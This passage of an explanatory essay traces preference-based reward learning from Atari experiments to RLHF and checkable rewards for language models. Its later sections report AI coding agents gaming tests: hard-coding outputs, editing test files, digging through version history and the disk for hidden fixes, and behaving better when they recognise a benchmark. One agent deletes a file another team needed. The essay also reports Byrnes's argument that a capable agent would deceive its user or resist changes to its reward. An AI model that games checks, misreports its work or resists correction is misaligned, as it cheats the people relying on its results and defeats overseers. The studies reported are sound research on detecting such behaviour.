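| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, and lower in the other seven games. In Breakout they reached 27% of the score that the true reward produced, and in Seaquest 4%. A program made every comparison correctly, so human mistakes can't explain these gaps. The Seaquest score is so low because the agent never learned to surface.

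Ibarz and colleagues object that the table isn't a fair test, because the labels covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of training, while the other agent saw the reward at every step. They expect that an agent shown the true reward on only 1% of its steps would do very badly, although they don't report results for one. Their objection is fair as a point about efficiency, but the table still shows somebody deciding whether to rely on comparisons how much performance they would lose in these games.

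Ibarz and colleagues describe the agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro. The human standard in Pong isn't very high, since the expert lost every recorded game except perhaps one, which was a tie.

Demonstrations mattered most in games where exploration is hard. Without them, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they had, and more comparisons didn't help in Hero. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode of play, gave a large part of the benefit.

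With only about 1,000 comparisons, agents also beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, the main exception, comparisons seriously damaged the agent's play unless it also had the automatic labels.

Demonstrations can hurt an agent's performance when the expert isn't very good. In Enduro, agents did better without them. In Breakout, the expert never sent the ball behind the wall, so automatic labels that preferred the expert's clips lowered the score.

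### DQN and A3C

Ibarz and colleagues also trained DQN without demonstrations and compared it with the 2017 results. They list those results under A3C. A2C is a synchronised version of that algorithm. All the labels were synthetic.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
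| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither algorithm is better overall. A3C did much better in Beam Rider, and DQN did much better in Breakout and Enduro. In two games, DQN scored lower with twice as many labels, which suggests that differences of a few thousand points in those games may mean little.

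On Enduro, DQN scored 1,600 with synthetic labels, so those labels contained the information needed to play well. The 2017 result therefore doesn't show that human labels taught something synthetic labels couldn't. A3C did better with human labels because it didn't explore enough to use the synthetic ones, and people's preference for any progress made up for that weakness.

### Where human labels misled the agent

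In the 2018 experiments, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning also supplied labels for agents that were given demonstrations. Human labels worked better than synthetic ones only in Beam Rider. They worked about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of this was due to carelessness. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates between 5% and 10% in the human labels. When they added mistakes at similar rates to synthetic labels, performance hardly changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips are ties, so the few informative labels matter a great deal.

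In the same game, the labeller's preferences also differed from the score. The labeller marked clips in which the character died as worse, hoping to help the agent, although the game takes no points away for a death. The agent became passive, which makes sense because the way to the first key leads past a deadly skull, and an agent that stands still never dies.

In Pong and Breakout, the problem was that the labeller valued hitting the ball over scoring. The instructions may have contributed to this in Breakout. The guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors lists hitting the ball with the paddle before breaking the blocks. If the 2018 contractors had the same guide, one who preferred the clip with more hits was arguably following it.

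Ibarz and colleagues expected people to be especially helpful in games where exploration is hard. The labeller did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But the agents got stuck in what the researchers call "reward pits", repeating the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring further. The CoastRunners problem suggests a reason. If people reward an agent for walking towards a ladder but don't penalise it equally for walking away, it can collect the reward repeatedly without climbing.

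Labellers' habit of rewarding progress helped in Enduro and Ant but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge. One difference is that a car that keeps gaining on others will eventually pass them, while avoiding death doesn't bring the player closer to a key. It is hard to predict whether a labeller's way of rewarding progress will help or hurt.

Another reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper had asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, suspecting that people respond to something more like the value of a situation than its immediate reward. Ibarz and colleagues partly answered this in their 2018 experiments by plotting the learned reward against the true one over stretches of play. In Q*bert, the reward learned from people didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two within a 25-step clip, but the reward learned from synthetic labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both matched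 the score well. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from people did not match the score.

### A reproduction by one person

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz reports that he expected to get the method working in three months but needed eight, and spent about $850 on computing. He trained one agent to play Pong from synthetic labels and another to drive level with traffic in Enduro from labels he provided himself. He limited the length of the Enduro game so that the weather wouldn't change, because the original agent had trouble with the background.

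His version left out several parts of the original. It had one reward model instead of three, chose clips at random, asked for comparisons at a constant rate and made no allowance for random answers. It still worked, which suggests that the basic idea doesn't depend on these refinements, at least in two fairly simple tasks.

The bugs he found show that accuracy alone is not enough to check a reward model. For a couple of months, an error in how the program rescaled rewards and pixels made training fail, although the model predicted preferences well. Later he corrected a mistake in the network's dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the agent stopped learning even though the accuracy looked the same. Settings he had considered reliable for a very simple task worked in only one of three repeated runs, which is also a reason to be careful with the 2017 results that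 came from single runs with human preferences.

In his notes to the reproduction, Rahtz also questions whether the reward model learns a general idea of good driving in Enduro. A few hundred comparisons cover nearly every position the car can have on the road, so the model might succeed by remembering examples instead. He suggests testing a much simpler model that finds the most similar clip and returns its rank.

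### Learning from ranked games

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asked whether a reward learned from bad play could produce good play. Their method, T-REX, starts with 12 recorded games ranked from worst to best. For Atari, the recordings came from an agent at different stages of its training. A reward model is trained on pairs of shorter excerpts, with the same formula as the 2017 work, to give higher total reward to excerpts from better games. A new agent then trains on that reward without further feedback.

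In one test, the researchers ranked the recordings by their true scores. In another, they showed pairs of videos to online workers and used the most common of six answers for each pair. The table shows the score of the best recording and the average score of the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Human answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
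| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat its best recording in seven of eight games with true rankings and in five with human rankings. This is impressive because its reward never changed during training, and agents with frozen rewards did badly in the 2018 experiments. The recordings probably helped because they ranged from poor to somewhat better play, while a reward model fitted to early clips is trained only on poor play.

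When choosing excerpts, the program also never pairs a later part of a worse game with an earlier part of a better one. Brown and colleagues explain that this encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on. This built-in assumption helps a lot in games where a good player survives longer and gets further. It was less useful in Pong, where the reward model came to prefer long games without a clear winner.

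A high score didn't always mean that the learned reward was good. In Q*bert, the reward predicted the scores of better games poorly, yet T-REX had its greatest success there by final score, earning 40 times as many points as the best recording. The agent had learned to make an enemy called Coily jump off the edge, which none of the recordings showed.

T-REX needs only 66 comparisons to rank 12 recorded games. Brown and colleagues contrast this with 3,400 in the 2018 work, but Ibarz and colleagues report that the scores Brown's team cites came from 6,800. Each of the 66 comparisons involves two whole games instead of two short clips, so the numbers don't measure the same amount of work. T-REX failed to learn Montezuma's Revenge and did poorly in Ms. Pac-Man from recordings of novice players.

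### Crowdsourced labels on recorded play

Human labels did better than synthetic ones in a more recent Atari test. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five games from paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained agents *offline*, meaning the agents learned only from existing recordings.

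Agents trained on the workers' labels had a higher average score than those trained on synthetic labels in all five games. The difference was large in Breakout, where the averages were 33.5 and 3.0, though agents trained on the true reward averaged 79.9. In Boxing, Enduro, Pong and Q*bert, scores varied so much across the three runs that the difference could be due to chance. In Pong, for example, the averages were 18.6 and 18.5.

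Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that the score doesn't capture, but one clear result in five isn't much evidence for that. The experiment does support the claim that people can match a program's labels when someone checks their work. The researchers gave workers five examples with explanations and threw out labels from those who disagreed too often with experts. In a separate test on a driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

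Offline training also makes the test easier in one respect. The learning algorithm used for Atari is designed to give low values to actions that are missing from the recordings, so the agent has less opportunity to find situations where the reward model is wrong.

### Accurate models that teach the wrong task

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. For each task, a program supplied more than 52,000 correct comparisons, about ten times as many as people made for an Atari game in 2017.

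| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The comparisons happened to include slightly more good situations at high speed than at low speed, so the model gave a small reward for speed, and the agent moved faster than any arm in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving further in that direction instead of getting closer to the mouth, so the robot could get more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

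Under the learned reward, the spinning arm scored 45 and an arm trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The agent had therefore correctly maximised the reward it was given, so weak learning algorithms did not cause the failure. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a great deal in the reaching task, but in the feeding task the true reward also used the misleading input.

Tien and colleagues fitted each reward model once and then left it unchanged, so their results don't contradict the success of joint training in Atari. People comparing new clips would probably have noticed a spinning arm. The results do show that many correct comparisons and high accuracy on new ones aren't enough.

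### What Atari can and cannot test

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent might do badly. The reward model may fail to fit the comparisons, the agent may fail to maximise the reward, people may make mistakes, or people may want something other than points. Experiments with synthetic labels can detect only the first two problems, because a program generates those labels from the score. The agent is therefore still learning from the score, but only through the limited information in the labels.

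Synthetic labels, computed from the game score, are useful for testing whether an agent can learn from preferences, and they make hundreds of runs practical. But most of the 2018 results, including the comparison with true-reward training, come from such labels, so those results provide little evidence about how well people can communicate a goal.

The tests with people are closer to real use, but less close than they appear, because contractors received a guide to good and bad events in each game, and the guides mostly describe what earns points. In Q*bert, that meant changing the colour of as many blocks as possible without falling off. Somebody therefore already knew the goal well enough to write it down in two lines, which may not be true for a task such as tidying a room.

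Even if the agent never receives the game's score, researchers can also use it to compare several settings and report the one that scores highest. Ibarz and colleagues, for instance, chose the scale of the learned reward by experiment. A person teaching a robot a new task has no such score and has to judge each attempt by watching.

Atari games leave an agent few ways to go wrong. In Breakout, the player can only move a paddle sideways, and almost everything worth doing involves hitting the ball. Agents trained on curiosity alone beat random play in most games, so part of a good score may come from the game's design rather than the feedback. A fairer test would give the agent many things to do, most of them useless for the task.

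This was one argument for BASALT, a competition first held in 2021 in the building game Minecraft. Its four tasks are each described in a paragraph of ordinary language: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the style of the village. Minecraft has no score for any of them. A player can also wander, dig, fight or burn the village down, so an agent is unlikely to make a good waterfall by accident. To rank the entries, people watch videos of two agents and decide which did the task better.

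Driving level with other cars in Enduro and doing a backflip were also tasks without a score in 2017, but they were demonstrations that the researchers judged themselves. BASALT is a contest in which people judge all entries under the same rules. Each evaluation takes human time and gives only a relative result, whereas an Atari score is exact and takes no human time. The judges can also be fooled, as people were when a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object, and without a true score to compare against, it is hard to measure how often that happens.

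## Learned rewards and checkable rewards in language model training

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. A good summary or a helpful reply, like a backflip, has no built-in score. Two years after the Atari paper, OpenAI applied the same method to text.

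### From clips to whole answers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. A labeller read a passage and picked the best of four continuations. Offering four instead of two spreads the cost of reading the passage over more answers. If the reward model gives the four answers rewards $r_1$ to $r_4$, the predicted probability of choosing the first is

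$$P(1) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

With two answers this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the training loss is the same as in the Atari work.

The Atari reward model rated every step of a clip, but the text reward model gives one number to a whole answer, which the policy receives after the last token, without discounting. The unknown constant in the learned reward could make an Atari agent seek or avoid the end of an episode, but it does no harm here because every answer gets exactly one reward, whatever its length. However, the reward doesn't show which sentence made the answer good.

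Training also started from GPT-2, which had already learned to write fluent English by predicting the next token in a huge collection of web pages (*pretraining*). Random Atari actions still produce valid play, but random tokens would give labellers nothing worth comparing. The reward model started from the same network, so it did not have to learn English from the labels. This probably explains why training for style needed so few labels. With 5,000 labels, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and using 20,000 labels did not improve the results.

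The third change was a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. If $x$ is the passage, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\rho$ the original, the policy maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Suppose training has made an answer 100 times as likely, and β = 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46, so the answer's score from the reward model must be higher by at least that much to offset it. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far training has moved the model. Ziegler and colleagues let it reach 10 for the cheerful style, so a typical answer became about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

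Labellers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It also kept the policy's answers close to the kind that people had judged to train the reward model.

### Copied summaries and the move to batches

Summarising went less well. After 60,000 labels, the models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

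A model can easily write accurate summaries by copying from the source text. The researchers checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each model. For the copying model, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labellers worked faster by checking mainly whether a summary was copied. As with the robot hand that seemed to grasp, the reward model may have predicted the labels well and still rewarded the wrong behaviour. The researchers' choices among four Reddit summaries matched the labellers' only 46% of the time, but matched one another's about 60%.

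They had collected these labels while the policy trained, as in the Atari work. A bug in any one part therefore stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already learned from that person's answers. They recommended working in batches instead, where researchers collect labels, fit the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect the next batch of labels on the new policy's outputs.

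Collecting labels in batches means training against a frozen reward model, which failed in Atari, but here the model is frozen for only one round at a time and the drift penalty is in place. Freezing can still hurt performance. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh labels 64% of the time over one whose labels all came from the original GPT-2's answers. Fresh labels made no difference on the style tasks.

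Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons in batches and put far more effort into working with the labellers, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The team used about 65,000 comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion weights, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

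Length explains some of this, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowers their preference rate by about five percentage points. The reward model was more biased toward length than people were. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested scored it higher 62.6% of the time. The labels also took thousands of hours, compared with five hours for each Atari game, so starting from a pretrained model doesn't remove the need for many hours of human labelling when the task is hard to judge.

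InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked of OpenAI's models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT later that year.

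### When more reward means worse answers

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before its rewards stopped matching human preferences. They trained several policies against one early reward model, with progressively weaker drift penalties, and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries, but more training made them worse even though the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, the summaries with higher predicted rewards were the ones people liked less.

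Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mapped this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about thousands of trained policies would have been too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the person. Its labels trained smaller reward models, and the policies maximised those. The large model's rating then served as the true reward, much as the hidden game score did in Atari. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original, the true reward gained through reinforcement learning closely followed

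$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ describes how quickly exploiting the reward model's errors reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.4.

| KL divergence | $d$ | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
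| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

The best stopping point is $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, which here corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20. A policy trained well past this point performs worse than the untrained model. The learned reward keeps rising, so someone watching only that number would not notice the decline.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. The popular drift penalty slowed the policy's movement along the curve, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable gain in the true reward at a given distance, so in their experiments it worked much like stopping early. But the "person" in these experiments was another neural network, trained in a similar way to the ones under test, and real people may disagree with a reward model in ways that another reward model doesn't.

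### Answers checked by a program

A program can check a language model's answers to some questions. A maths problem may have a known answer, and a programming exercise may come with *unit tests*, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Like a game score, rewards based on these checks are automatic and consistent, and they need no reward model.

The best-documented case of training with checkable rewards is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) trained a first version, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone. One reward came from a program that checked the final answer to each maths problem and ran each piece of code against tests. A second, with the same weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning between markers, but neither depended on what the reasoning said.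 R1-Zero's share of correct answers on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

The algorithm learns no Q-values. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the program turns their rewards into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ become less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. DQN had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where it never reached the first key. Pretraining makes the sparse reward usable here, since the model already solved about one in six AIME problems before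 this training began.

DeepSeek says it did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because such a model may suffer from reward hacking during long training runs, and because retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the process. Reward hacking corresponds to the downward part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where further training against the learned reward lowers the true reward. This decline does not occur with a correct answer key, because an answer that matches the key is right however long training runs.

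### Tasks that still depend on preferences

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was unpleasant to read and mixed languages. To make the released R1 more generally useful, DeepSeek brought back learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 adds that DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking.

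Other reports describe a similar division. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fixed rules where a program can check the result, a model that compares the answer with a reference where one exists, and, for the rest, a reward model trained on human preferences. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a language model marks each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that prompt. In Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2.5 (2026), AI judges also score general tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback.

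People can tell a better answer from a worse one in these general tasks, but they have no answer key to grade against. The tasks include creative writing, open-ended advice, tone, and deciding when to refuse a request. AI models now do a growing share of the judging, which is cheaper than using people. But people still supply the criteria, and a policy can exploit an AI judge's errors, just as it can exploit those of a fitted reward model.

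### Cheating on coding tests

Rewarding a model for matching a maths answer key closely matches what people want, which is the right number. Unit tests are a less reliable measure, because a program meant to sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three expected outputs. The agent then gets the full reward for useless code, much as the boat in CoastRunners was rewarded for circling in its lagoon.

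Bug-fixing tasks have another loophole. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must repair real bugs in open-source software. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that later versions of the software already contain the fixes, so an agent that can get hold of one can copy the fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran tasks of this kind under stricter conditions to measure the effect of such shortcuts. The pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 91.2% to 82.0%, while OpenAI's models generally lost less. Cursor's own model had the largest drop in one part of the study, which makes the company's account more believable than most vendors' measurements.

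*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways to detect cheating on checkable rewards. Agents worked on programming problems in a setting where they could easily store the test answers or edit the test files. The researchers looked for cheating with hidden tests, a check for edited files, and a language model that read the code. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, while hidden tests, the obvious remedy, added only a minimal improvement. The best guard on the checkable reward was therefore the kind of judge that checkable rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

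It is harder to establish whether training on checkable rewards causes the cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. R1-Zero cheated substantially more than DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same pretrained model. This suggests that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning caused the difference, but V3 was trained on example answers and with some reinforcement learning too, so the two models differ in more than one way.

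Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, used problems the models had not seen and blocked every route by which the answer could leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. The agents searched the project's history for the official repair, then the files where the version-control system stores that history, then the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak the answer. The searches fit that explanation but don't prove it, because a capable agent that was stuck might try the same things without having been rewarded for them.

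What agents learn about the reward also affects how often they cheat. In an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Instructions not to cheat can reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to.

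Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. METR usually summarizes a model's ability as the time people need for the tasks it can complete. For GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder gives that time as either 11 hours or far more than 16.

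The newest figures are lower for some companies. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The table gives the rates reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Share of scenarios with reward hacking |
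|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of these tests don't involve coding. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The uncertainty is also wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour.

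A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the findings very tentative, and the contrast comes from a single environment. On the same researcher's wider benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%, whereas Gray Swan reported 4.1% for both. Rates from different tests can't be compared, and none of them measures how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

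### Where rewards should come from

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, think the field has relied too much on people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that people usually compare answers before anybody has acted on them, which they call human prejudgment. A cook who rates a cake recipe by reading it is predicting how the cake will taste, and may be wrong. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.

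They want rewards from the environment instead, such as exam results, energy use, profit, or how the cake tasted. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more. A proof checker confirmed which were correct, so no mathematician had to judge in advance whether its steps were promising.

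Learning from human preferences does have a ceiling, but it depends on what people can recognise rather than what they can do, as the Bowling experiment showed. The ceiling matters most when people can't tell a better answer from a worse one, for example when judging a long proof or a plan whose effects take years to appear.

Silver and Sutton still give people a role. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user became unhappy with the result, their feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton argue that people could then correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. Sutton has since acted on part of the programme. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's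 aim as building an agent that keeps learning from its own experience.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He doesn't dispute that agents trained this way could become very capable, which is why the omission worries him. Even when rewards are based on measurements of the world, somebody has to choose which measurements to use and how to combine them. A capable agent rewarded for its user's heart rate and steps has reason to tamper with the tracker or bully the user into walking. Adding the user's approval to the reward gives the agent a reason to win that approval by deception.

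Byrnes doesn't think correcting the reward later would solve the problem either. Changing the reward would stop the agent from getting what it currently pursues, so a sufficiently capable agent would hide the problem or prevent the change. People learn from experience without all becoming ruthless, which he attributes to innate social drives. These drives amount to a reward function that evolution built into the brain, and nobody yet knows how to write it down.

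The evidence on ability favours Silver and Sutton. R1-Zero improved enormously without anyone judging its reasoning, and DeepSeek's work with learned reward models shows why it is valuable for a reward to stay accurate as a model is trained against it. The coding results favour Byrnes on the choice of reward. Test results are facts about the environment rather than raters' opinions, yet agents still got the reward without doing the work. Defenders of learning from experience could answer that a test suite is only a stand-in for whether the software works for its users. But that takes longer to find out, and somebody would still have to decide how to measure it.

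So far, the evidence on correcting learned rewards comes from weak agents. In Atari, new human comparisons repaired the reward while people could see what was going wrong, but a Pong agent could not know that anyone was about to change its reward.
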